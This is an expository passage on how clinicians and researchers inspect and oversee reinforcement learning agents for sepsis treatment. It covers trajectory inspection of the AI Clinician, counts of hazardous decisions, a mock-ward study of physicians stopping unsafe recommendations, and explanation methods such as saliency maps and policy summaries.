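Jeter and colleagues also examined one patient's trajectory. They used their own version of the agent, built with one-hour steps and data from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. The patient's blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period while the agent recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that Jeter's team had used a different model and a single "cherry-picked" trajectory. They rejected "proof-by-example" because any large group of patients includes outliers.

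Trajectory inspection, the method of Ji and colleagues, uses individual patients to find out what to test. It has five steps.

1. Select cases in which the agent is surprising. One search looks for states where the recommended treatment makes up at most 1% of what clinicians did and is much more aggressive than usual. The other looks for starting states in which the model predicts far better outcomes than patients really had.
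2. Simulate forward from a real patient's state. The computer takes a treatment from the policy, draws the next state from the transition probabilities, and repeats this until the patient's trajectory ends or reaches 20 steps. It does this five times, because the transitions are random.
3. Compare the simulated trajectories with the patient's real vital signs, treatment and medical notes, and mark whatever looks clinically implausible.
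4. Form a hypothesis about what in the data or the model could have produced it.
5. Test the hypothesis on the whole dataset.

For the search based on outcomes, the surprise in starting state s is

$$\Delta(s)=\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s}\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\hat R_{ik}-R_i\right)$$

where n_s is the number of real patients who started there, R_i is the reward for patient i and R̂_ik is the reward in that patient's kth simulation. The largest possible value is 200, when every real patient died and every simulated one survived.

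Ji and colleagues built a replica of the AI Clinician from its published code and applied the method to it. Their team consisted of one physician, Sanjat Kanjilal, and three researchers at MIT's computer science laboratory. They did not recruit other clinicians, so the study shows what a mixed team can find but does not measure how well doctors in general detect faults.

### A patient recovering from heart surgery

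The search for aggressive treatment found a state in which nearly all the measurements were normal and the white blood cell count was slightly raised. Clinicians most often gave patients in this state 30 ml of fluid over four hours, about enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The agent recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The state occurred 632 times in the training data, and clinicians chose the agent's treatment in six of those cases.

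One of these patients was a woman recovering from coronary bypass surgery. Her notes recorded signs of fluid in the lungs about 12 hours into her stay in intensive care. By 20 hours, when the simulations began, her doctors had greatly reduced or stopped both treatments. They later gave her drugs to remove fluid, and she went home in good condition five days after the operation. The agent's plan would have restarted both treatments and probably raised the risk of more fluid building up in her lungs.

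In two of the five simulated trajectories, the patient left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, and in most of the five she left while still on the drug. Doctors normally wean patients off vasopressors and then monitor them for a while. Her simulated blood pressure also barely changed at the step after she received the drug, although vasopressors work within half an hour.

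To recognise these problems, a reader needs to know what vasopressors do and how patients leave intensive care, but not how the agent learned. The physician was also judging both the policy, which chose the dose, and the simulator it had trained on, which produced the early discharge and the unresponsive blood pressure. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of such simulators, warns that a learned simulator can amplify bias if it is wrong, and calls for checks of clinical plausibility.

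### Causes in the data

The six patients in that state who received the heavy treatment all survived. Clinicians gave the usual treatment 161 times, with 148 survivals and 13 deaths. The agent therefore learned that the heavy treatment was better. But if the true survival rate were 92% with either treatment, all six patients would survive 60% of the time by chance.

To check how common this was, Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which clinicians had most rarely chosen the agent's preferred treatment. On average, clinicians had chosen that treatment 6.4 times in each state and the usual treatment 154.5 times. Clinicians usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the agent recommended one in 87. These states made up about a quarter of the training data. Komorowski and colleagues had written that the agent did not suggest decisions that doctors almost never took, and that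 its choice accounted for more than 5% of real decisions in over two-thirds of states. Many of the rare choices fell in the remaining third, and the rule requiring five precedents was too weak to exclude them.

One remedy is to limit the agent to treatments that clinicians often choose. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds a policy from the most common choices in each state. This makes the policy easier to evaluate but rules out any improvement that depends on a treatment clinicians rarely try.

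The early discharges arose because the developers had cut every trajectory off at 20 steps and attached the patient's eventual survival or death to the end. If a patient was still in intensive care at step 20, the data showed the stay ending there. The model had no information about how long a patient had been in hospital, so it could not learn that these endings occurred only at step 20. It predicted them at earlier steps too, and gave even a newly admitted patient in critical condition some chance of leaving immediately.

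In 2019, Komorowski and colleagues tested their model's fit and found that simulated stays averaged 14.51 steps, against 14.42 in the data. In Ji and colleagues' replica, however, simulated stays were most often short, while real stays clustered around a typical length.

Discharge on vasopressors was also common in the simulations. Among trajectories that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% of the simulated ones ended with the patient on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% of the real ones. The four-hour steps may be partly responsible, because the data record only the highest dose in each interval. A patient who needed the drug for the first 20 minutes of the final interval and was stable for the rest would appear to leave while receiving it. Jeter and colleagues had warned about this kind of error in their critique.

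The search for good outcomes led to a man who had collapsed and later died. He survived in all five simulations, two of which ended within the first four hours. His notes described advanced lung cancer, which fluids and vasopressors cannot cure. Ji and colleagues suggested that the model lacked information about underlying disease, and that survival may have been the wrong goal for a patient whose doctors might already have been aiming for comfort. They did not test either idea. They also did not correct the faults they found and retrain the agent, which would have been the best check on their explanations.

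### Hazards that clinicians define in advance

Clinicians can also define in advance what an agent must not do, then count how often it does so. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The team included safety engineers from the University of York and three of the AI Clinician's creators. Expert clinicians helped define four hazards, covering too little or too much of each treatment, and the team counted how often they occurred across 984,269 decision points in the Boston records.

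| Hazard | Times the situation arose | Times clinicians took the hazardous decision |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| High blood pressure, but the maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Very low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins, but no fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Adequate blood pressure and signs of excess fluid, but the maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

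Clinicians made one of the listed decisions 21,489 times, and the original agent would have done so 20,079 times. The rows add up to slightly more, presumably because one decision can count under two hazards. The agent had a lower rate than clinicians for three of the hazards. For patients with low pressure in the central veins, the difference was not statistically significant.

These figures probably make doctors look worse than they were, because a fixed list of hazards counts a decision as unsafe whatever the reason for it. Doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, so they may have decided to tolerate it. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure, and some near the end of life had declined further treatment.

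Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a decision matched one of the hazards, and retrained the agent. The retrained agent took 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12% fewer than the clinicians but only about 6% fewer than the original agent. The improvement may have been small because the agent chooses a single dose for each of its 750 states. If a state includes patients just above and just below a blood pressure limit, the agent has to give them all the same dose, even with the penalty.

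The study reports that the change had little effect on performance, with an estimated value of 90 for the retrained agent, 99.5 for the original and 0 for the clinicians. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that these values depend on the reward function, which differed between the two agents. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), which trains sepsis agents on a different kind of reward, calls such direct comparisons ill-posed. The clinicians' score is also strange, because if the survival reward still ran from −100 to +100, a score of 0 would mean that half of their patients died. In the original study, about a fifth did. The counts of hazardous decisions are more useful because a clinician can check what each one means.

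### How much the records can teach

Even a well-designed agent can learn only if different treatments lead to visibly different results. In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) tested whether they do, using records of 33,779 intensive care patients. They trained models to predict how three measures of illness severity would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Adding the doses patients received during that time barely improved the predictions. When the researchers replaced the real doses with zeros or with doses from other patients, the error changed by no more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

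Fluids and vasopressors clearly affect patients. But doctors may keep within a range of doses that work about equally well, or differences between patients that the records omit may hide the effect. The models may also have failed to use the dose information properly, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. If the records do contain so little information about the effects of treatment, the agent's preference for one dose over another may be mostly noise. A clinician who finds a recommendation hard to explain would then be right to suspect that it has no medical basis.

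Gottesman and colleagues trained a simple sepsis agent five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point of the algorithm that grouped patients into states. The later versions agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. A physician who reviews one version therefore learns little about the next, even when the developers have not deliberately changed anything.

### Recent reviews by clinicians

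*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compared an off-policy score with expert judgement. The system it studied predicted the risk of death under 12 treatment plans from the records of similar patients and recommended the plan with the lowest risk. It did not use reinforcement learning. In 6,928 patients, the system scored higher than the original doctors overall, but it had no advantage in complex cases where the reasonable treatments varied widely or where several organ systems had abnormal results.

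A panel of five sepsis experts then rated every treatment option in six complex cases. Following the system's single recommendation each time would have produced an optimal choice in only 31.8% of decisions, while critical care physicians in the same study chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time without AI advice. This weakness was not apparent from the overall score. The physicians' result also suggests a risk in trajectory inspection, because a single doctor reviewing a difficult case may well disagree with a panel of specialists.

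*Automatic therapy planning based on concept drift* (2026) describes one physiotherapist's review of a system that plans rehabilitation games for stroke patients. The physiotherapist examined the system's states, reward function and policy, then judged 72 cases, choosing an action in each before seeing the system's choice. The order matters because a reviewer who sees the system's choice first may find reasons to agree with it. Ji and colleagues' reviewers did not choose an action first, and they knew that each case had been selected for being surprising.

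Published results for a whole policy give clinicians less to examine. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used records from 232 hospitals to develop and test an agent that decides only when to start vasopressin, an additional vasopressor. The agent would have started it in 87% of patients, against 31% in practice, and the odds of death were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the agent's. Lesnick, summarizing the study for clinicians on JournalFeed, called it interesting but not practice-changing until better data were available. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted by CHEST Physician, said the study did not establish that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

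### Faults that inspection can miss

Ji and colleagues presented two patients in detail. They chose extreme cases to make faults easier to find, so estimating how common the faults are requires the later tests on the whole dataset. A random sample would be fairer, but a small one could easily miss a rare fault. The study had no planted defects and no sound agent for comparison, so it provides neither a hit rate nor a false alarm rate.

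The searches can miss mistakes too. The search for aggressive treatment misses patients whom the agent undertreats, such as Jeter and colleagues' patient, who had low blood pressure and no recommended treatment. The search for good outcomes could find such a patient only if the simulator also predicted an unusually good result. The search for aggressive treatment also misses any mistake that the agent copied from doctors, because it selects only treatments that doctors rarely gave. Festor and colleagues' list of hazards does include untreated low blood pressure, but such a list covers only the hazards that people anticipated.

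Medical notes create a different problem because they give reviewers hindsight. The reviewers knew that the man who collapsed had lung cancer, but his doctors discovered this only during his stay, and the agent never received the diagnosis. Knowing about the cancer makes it easy to reject the prediction that he would survive, but it is a less fair basis for criticising an early treatment decision, which has to rest on what was known at the time.

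An implausible recommendation may also be correct. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which tested sepsis recommendations in a simulated ward, notes that this kind of treatment has no agreed right answer, and that clinicians will have to distinguish new but better advice from harmful advice. The reviewers had unusually clear evidence for their judgment about the surgical patient, because she recovered well without the extra treatment.

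Finally, the physician depends on a developer to explain what went wrong. A doctor can see that a patient leaves intensive care too soon, but can't suspect the 20-step limit as the cause without knowing about it. Gottesman and colleagues describe an agent that put patients on breathing tubes far more often than doctors did. The tube was the only treatment the developers had let it choose, so it used the tube whenever a patient seemed to need more care. When the developers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the overuse disappeared. A clinician who didn't know about the restriction might have concluded that the agent overestimated the tube's benefits.

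## Clinicians deciding whether to stop a recommendation

The physician who helped inspect the AI Clinician's simulated patients had medical notes, a team of computer scientists and no deadline, but a doctor at the bedside has perhaps a few minutes to judge one recommendation for one patient. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that tested how well doctors do this in a mock intensive care ward. Three of the five researchers had helped create the AI Clinician.

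### A simulated ward round

Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each visited six simulated patients with sepsis. A mannequin stood in for the patient, a monitor displayed vital signs, and one of the researchers played the nurse. The physician examined the patient, read the chart and prescribed hourly doses of fluids and a vasopressor. A large screen then displayed an AI system's recommended doses, and the physician could revise the prescription. Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They asked separately whether the physician agreed with it, since a physician can disagree with a dose without considering it dangerous.

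The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using an AI system, with one safe and one unsafe recommendation for every patient. The unsafe ones called for far too much or far too little of a drug, such as a steep increase in vasopressors for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, always starting with a safe one, for a total of 152 safe and 76 unsafe recommendations across all physicians.

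| Physician's response | Safe recommendations | Unsafe recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped it | 29% | 83% |
| Asked for a second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Did either or both | Not reported | 92% |

According to the abstract, clinicians rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, but these figures measure different things. The 92% includes cases where physicians only asked for a second opinion, while the 29% counts only outright stops. Because physicians asked for a second opinion on 36% of safe recommendations, the comparable figure for safe ones must lie between 36% and 65%.

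The researchers assumed that a senior colleague would most likely have rejected the unsafe recommendations, but nobody in the experiment gave a second opinion. This assumption has little effect on the total share stopped. If colleagues had caught 83% of the unsafe recommendations that reached them, they and the physicians together would still have stopped just over 90%. The workload is a larger drawback, because physicians wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they had seen a recommendation.

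Physicians with less than five years in intensive care stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and more experienced ones stopped 83%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The juniors asked for second opinions far more often (70% versus 28%). Juniors either stopped or sought a second opinion on 94% of unsafe recommendations, and seniors did so on 91%. Junior doctors may therefore be about as safe as senior ones with such a tool, if a senior colleague is available to give a second opinion.

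In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times to change the physician's mind, following a script that covered the technology's benefits and limitations and the legal position. Two of the 38 physicians, both juniors, switched from stopping the recommendation to accepting it. With so few physicians, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 18%. A trusted colleague or an impatient consultant might be more persuasive than a researcher following a script.

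A recommendation can influence even a physician who stops it. The researchers measured influence as

$$I=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose}-\text{initial dose}}$$

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. A doctor who plans a vasopressor dose of 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18 has an influence score of 0.2, and may well have pressed the stop button too. Physicians changed at least one dose in 46% of cases. On average, the vasopressor dose moved by 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute after a safe recommendation and by 0.08 after an unsafe one. Physicians who did not ask for a second opinion seemed to be less susceptible.

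### How many stops would be justified

Signal detection theory treats the 83% as a hit rate and the 29% as a false alarm rate. Sensitivity is then

$$d'=z(0.83)-z(0.29)\approx 0.95-(-0.55)=1.5$$

This sensitivity is well above zero, but safe and unsafe cases still overlap considerably. Under the usual assumptions, a physician with this sensitivity who saw a safe and an unsafe recommendation side by side would pick out the unsafe one about 86% of the time. The criterion c is about −0.2, a slight bias toward stopping. The sensitivity and the criterion describe the group, because two unsafe cases are far too few to measure any individual.

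In the experiment, physicians stopped 63 unsafe recommendations and 44 safe ones, so 59% of their stops were justified. That proportion depends on how common unsafe recommendations are. If b is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, the share of justified stops is

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{stopped})=\frac{bH}{bH+(1-b)F}$$

The researchers had set b at one in three. Suppose, for illustration, that a real system makes one unsafe recommendation in a hundred and that physicians respond at the same rates. Out of 10,000 recommendations, they would stop 83 of the 100 unsafe ones and 2,871 of the 9,900 safe ones, so about 3% of their stops would be justified. In 2022, Festor and colleagues checked the original AI Clinician against their list of hazards and found that about 2% of its decisions matched one. At that rate, about 6% of stops would be justified.

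The rates would probably change, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible too. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that false alarms also became less common when targets were rare in experiments with people labelling images. Judging a drug dose is a different task from searching an image, but a similar shift would not be surprising. If the physicians' hit rate fell to 70% and their sensitivity stayed at 1.5, their false alarm rate would fall to about 16%. Even then, only 4%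 of stops would be justified, and the physicians would miss 30% of the unsafe recommendations.

A low share of justified stops may do little harm. When a doctor stops a safe recommendation, the patient gets the doctor's own treatment. If that is just as good, the hospital loses only some time. If the agent's treatment is better, the patient loses the benefit, and at a false alarm rate of 29% this would happen to more than a quarter of patients with safe recommendations. Gaube and colleagues note that the perceived drawbacks of intervening affect how overseers interpret what they see. In the mock ward, stopping had no drawbacks. Doctors might well stop fewer recommendations, both good and bad, if they had to justify every stop in writing.

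Other features of the experiment probably made unsafe recommendations easier to catch than they would be in practice. Their doses were deliberately extreme, and other doctors who tried the cases beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. Errors that doctors disagree about would be harder to spot. The physicians had also just chosen their own doses, which gave them something to compare the recommendation with, and they had no other patients waiting. They knew that the tool had performed well on past records but that nobody had tested it on new patients. This gave them a reason to be suspicious, and may have led them to stop more safe recommendations as well. About eight of the 38 had some experience of AI research, so not all of them were strictly domain experts without machine-learning training, though the researchers found no sign that this affected the results.

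The physicians also judged only one recommendation per patient. A learned policy makes a series of decisions, and several modest doses can add up to harm that a physician could not notice from a single decision.

### What the physicians looked at

The 38 physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. They blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI screen and its explanations as when looking at the chart, monitor and mannequin. People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the physicians may have given the AI material less careful attention.

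Four explanations surrounded each recommendation:

- a sentence on how much better the system rated its choice than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five measurements that had contributed most to the recommendation
- the three past patients who had most influenced the system's training

Almost all the extra attention in unsafe cases went to the recommendation itself, although in theory a doctor could also reject a strange dose after reading the explanation and finding that it makes no sense. Each explanation received an average of 75 fixations in safe cases and 94 in unsafe ones. A study of 19 people is too small to distinguish this increase of a quarter from chance, so it would be wrong to conclude that physicians ignored the explanations.

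The experiment also could not show whether a good explanation helps, because the researchers displayed the same explanations for each patient whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. Clinicians can hardly learn what is wrong with a dose from an explanation that stays the same when the dose changes drastically. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that varying the explanations would have required a larger experiment.

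Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but how useful they found each type did not correlate with how much they looked at it. The explanation that used past patients scored only 1.4, yet physicians looked at it more than any other, after adjusting for the space each took up on the screen. It contained a lot of text, so it may have taken longer to read.

An earlier experiment had already suggested that explaining an AI's recommendation does little to change its influence on doctors. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive care doctors written cases and doses from the AI Clinician. Doctors who saw the AI's suggestion prescribed fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 ml per hour from those of doctors who did not see it. When the suggestion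 came with a list of the most important measurements, the difference was 85 ml. Several doctors commented that the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. The researchers saw a paradox in this, because such a system is promising for its ability to find patterns that doctors have not noticed, but an explanation based on an unfamiliar pattern is unlikely to persuade them.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

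Doctors who talk through their decisions often do something between accepting a recommendation and rejecting it, which a stop button does not allow. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians at a US academic hospital system to think aloud while making treatment decisions for four patients from real records. Most were senior physicians, and the rest were doctors in specialist training or advanced practice providers, who also make independent decisions about sepsis. The recommendations came from a real reinforcement learning agent, a replica of the AI Clinician trained on data from 18,143 patients. The researchers chose moments when the agent's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done.

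Each clinician treated one patient without the agent. For the other three, they saw the agent's recommendation first as plain text, then with a chart of the measurements behind it, and then with a chart ranking five alternative treatments. The clinicians decided whether to increase, decrease or maintain each of the two treatments. They chose the same combination as the agent 42% of the time when they saw its recommendation and 33% when they did not. The charts made the agent seem more useful but did not noticeably change how often clinicians agreed with it.

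From the transcripts, the researchers identified four patterns of behaviour.

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision on their own assessment |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts of a recommendation and changed, rejected or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Followed the agent completely when unsure, and otherwise overruled it |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

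Clinicians who negotiated might accept the fluids and refuse the vasopressor, or agree with the treatment but not the dose. One senior physician thought a vasopressor recommendation was reasonable but would have given fluids first and added the drug a couple of hours later if the fluids had not worked. The twelve who negotiated still made half of their decisions without any help from the agent, but they rated it more useful than the other clinicians did (4.6 out of 7, against 2.8). The patterns did not seem to follow seniority, and both clinicians who relied on the agent were senior physicians.

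The agent's design caused some of the disagreement. Its middle level of fluids was 75 ml over four hours, because the developers had set the levels by how often doctors gave each amount, and doctors usually give little. One physician had never ordered so small a dose and compared it to "sprinkling water on her". Others were unwilling to commit an unstable patient to a four-hour plan. A clinician who stopped these recommendations would have been right to object to the dose or the timing, but the objection would be weak evidence of whether the agent had chosen the right drug.

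Partial acceptance also undermines the estimate behind the recommendation. The AI Clinician ranks each treatment a in a state s by

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,G \mid a \text{ now, then the agent's choice at every later step}\,\right]$$

where G is the return. A doctor who gives the fluids, postpones the vasopressor and reassesses after two hours is following a plan whose value nobody has estimated. The result may be better or worse than the agent's plan, and the agent's published score does not cover it.

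Sivaraman and colleagues later measured partial acceptance among 228 critical care physicians in the 2026 experiment on complex sepsis cases, where the system's single recommendation was optimal less than a third of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation still chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions. This was about nine percentage points higher than the rate among physicians without advice, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The experiment therefore shows that physicians could withstand weak advice, but not that they benefited from it.

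Seeing a recommendation raised the share of physicians who chose exactly that treatment from 8% to 27%, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. The quality of the advice instead affected how often they chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the recommended fluids with one more vasopressor. These choices fell from 49% to 21% when the advice was good and rose from 26% to 39% when it was poor, although the rise on its own was not statistically significant. When the advice was poor, neighbouring treatments were also optimal far more often than more distant ones. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, a score that records only whether physicians accepted or stopped each recommendation would miss much of their skill.

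Seven physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. Physicians who instead saw a list of treatments to avoid did worse, choosing an optimal treatment 42.9% of the time. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that designers should judge AI information by how it affects a clinician's reasoning, such as by drawing attention to an alternative or a contradiction. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues also report that no hospital has adopted a system that recommends sepsis treatment, because of concerns about bias and a poor fit with how experts decide.

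### Disagreement as an ambiguous signal

In a 2023 think-aloud study, one clinician rejected a recommendation to start a vasopressor before giving fluids, saying, "We never jump straight to vasopressors." Standard guidelines put fluids first but leave room for individual judgement, and some evidence suggests that starting vasopressors early can help. Sivaraman and colleagues concluded that it was impossible to know whether the agent's recommendation was better.

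A system can improve on standard care only if its recommendations sometimes differ from what clinicians would choose. Another clinician in the study said that a system could earn trust by matching the clinician's own decisions 95% of the time. Such a system could save a lot of work, but it could improve at most one in twenty of that clinician's decisions. A recommendation that differs from the clinician's choice may therefore be a mistake or an improvement, and the clinician usually cannot tell which from the dose alone.

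*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which a system's recommendations lead to better outcomes on average but occasionally to worse ones, and the user has no context for telling the better recommendations from the worse. The researchers say clinicians must therefore think critically about how reasonable each recommendation is, to separate new and better advice from harmful advice.

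A simple calculation indicates when this would work. Take only the cases in which agent and clinician disagree. Suppose the agent's plan is better in a proportion p of them, with an average benefit of B compared with the clinician's plan, and worse in the rest, with an average harm of L. The clinician stops a share H of the worse plans and a share F of the better ones. Patients then do better than they would if the clinician accepted everything only when

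$$\frac{H}{F}>\frac{pB}{(1-p)L}$$

If the agent is right in 60% of disagreements, and benefits and harms are equally large, H has to be more than 1.5 times F for interventions to improve results. In the mock ward it was about 2.9 times F, well above that threshold. If the agent is right in 95% of disagreements, H has to be more than 19 times F, and clinicians with the same rates would make results worse by intervening. But if the agent is right in 95% of disagreements and its mistakes do ten times as much harm as its improvements do good, H only has to be more than 1.9 times F, and the same clinicians would improve results.

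The rates from the mock ward may not apply to this calculation, though. The researchers designed the unsafe recommendations so that most clinicians would find them inappropriate, and a panel of intensive care doctors confirmed that they were. An unusual but better recommendation, if any had appeared, would have counted as unsafe. The experiment therefore tested how well physicians distinguish ordinary doses from extreme ones, but not whether they can tell which unusual recommendations are good, as the proposed answer requires. Physicians also prescribed widely different doses for the same patient. Their initial fluid doses differed from the group's mean by an average of 217 ml per hour, so some of the 44 stops of safe recommendations may have been ordinary differences of opinion between doctors.

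To test the answer properly, researchers would need recommendations that are known to be better than usual practice but look wrong to most doctors. These are hard to find because someone must first show that they benefit patients. Several of the clinicians interviewed in 2023 wanted a randomised trial before they would trust the agent. But a trial can measure the agent's value only if doctors follow its recommendations, and they are reluctant to do so without the trial. To reduce this problem, Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that developers and clinicians could select particular recommendations for particular kinds of patient, validate each separately and introduce them in stages. Doctors would then have evidence about each recommendation and would rely less on whether it looked reasonable.

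Clinicians can also gather evidence that the agent lacks. Eleven of the 24 said they would want more information from the bedside. One said that if they disagreed with the agent about fluids, they would raise the patient's legs, which briefly returns extra blood to the heart, and use ultrasound to see whether more fluid was likely to help. A doctor who overrules the agent after such a test has a much better reason than one who does so because the dose is unfamiliar. In the mock ward, however, physicians looked no more at the mannequin, chart or monitor after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. They had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, and they could probably learn little more from a mannequin, so they might check more carefully with a real patient.

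## Explanations and selected clips for people outside machine learning

Other researchers have tested more directly whether a good explanation helps people catch a bad recommendation, which the mock ward experiment left open. They gave people an agent with a known defect or goal, added an explanation, and checked what people could then work out. Nearly all the participants were lay people, and most of the agents played simple video games that a volunteer can learn in minutes.

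### How the aids work

A saliency map colours the parts of the agent's input that most affect its calculations. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, made such maps for an agent that controls a tank in a strategy game. They altered one object on the screen at a time, for example by turning an enemy into a friend, and calculated

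$$\Delta_u=\left|\,Q(s'_u,a)-Q(s,a)\,\right|$$

Here Q(s, a) is again the expected return, and s′_u is state s with object u altered. Objects with a larger difference appear brighter on the map. Because the formula drops the sign, the map shows that a bright fort mattered to the decision, but not whether it attracted or deterred the agent. Some maps may hardly reflect the agent at all. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, cite an experiment in which certain methods produced the same maps even after researchers randomised the model's parameters.

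Reward decomposition splits the agent's expectations into parts. The developers divide the reward function into components c and train the agent to estimate each one separately, so that

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c}Q_c(s,a)$$

A chart then shows one bar per component for each action. Suppose the airport's agent also loses points for tight spacing between aircraft. It predicts that it will lose 4 points for delay and 1 for spacing with a long loop, and 12 and 3 with a direct approach. The controller can see that the agent chose the loop mainly to reduce delay. A bar labeled "delay within 40 miles" would also show the controller the boundary, which the radar screen does not mark. But the reward function does not count waiting farther out, so the chart has no bar for it, and the controller would have to notice that it is missing. Developers also have to build in the decomposition before training, so a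 hospital cannot simply add it to an agent it has bought.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of a situation in which the agent would have acted differently. In one example from the game Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots, but if one enemy is missing it moves right instead. Olson and colleagues produce such pictures with a neural network that first compresses the agent's view of the current state into a list of numbers, z_s. It then searches for the closest list at which the agent would prefer a different action a′:

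$$z^{*}=\arg\min_{z}\lVert z-z_s\rVert^2\quad\text{such that the agent's preferred action at } z \text{ is } a'$$

A second network turns the result back into a picture of the game. The user sees the original picture, the altered one and a copy with the differences highlighted. A simpler method, nearest-neighbour search, looks through recorded games for the most similar moment at which the agent did something else. Its pictures are always real, but even the closest match may differ a lot from the original.

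Counterfactual explanations can also be given in words. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022), a user who expected a robot to take the short route can ask why it did not. The program simulates both routes and uses extra models, trained alongside the agent, to estimate how strongly each source of reward or penalty affects each route. The answer might be that the short route passes close to some stairs.

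These aids explain single decisions. A policy summary is a short set of clips chosen to show how an agent behaves in general. The best-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, picks moments at which the choice of action matters most. As *From Actions to Words* (2025) sets out, the program runs the agent in simulation and scores each state by

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

If the best action in a state has an expected return of 40 and the worst has −60, the state scores 100. On an empty road, where every action leads to much the same result, the score is close to zero. The program keeps a fixed number of high-scoring states and adds a few steps before and after each one to make a clip. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary to avoid showing the same kind of moment repeatedly.

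Relying on the agent's own estimates for the scores is a weakness for oversight. An agent that isn't penalized for making aircraft wait 45 miles out will probably give that decision a low score, so the summary may leave out the loop that a controller most needs to see. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) instead chooses clips by modelling the viewer. A viewer might assume that the agent will repeat what it did in similar situations, or might infer its goal and predict its actions from that, and the best clips differ between the two cases. A professional may well assume instead that the agent wants what a colleague would want.

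Side-by-side clips show two policies starting from the same position, usually an agent before and after an update. The viewer can see where they begin to act differently, but what the viewer learns depends heavily on which position the program picks.

### An agent that could not see its own ship

Olson and colleagues wanted a tool for acceptance testing, the check a user makes before putting an agent to work. To test it, they needed an agent with a flaw that did not show in its score or its play, which was hard to make. An agent that could see only half the screen stayed in that half. One that could not see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. One that could not see the barriers played normally, because it had learned where they were. The researchers finally hid the agent's own ship from it. This agent's average score was almost the same as the normal agent's after 160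 million steps of training, compared with 50 million for the normal agent.

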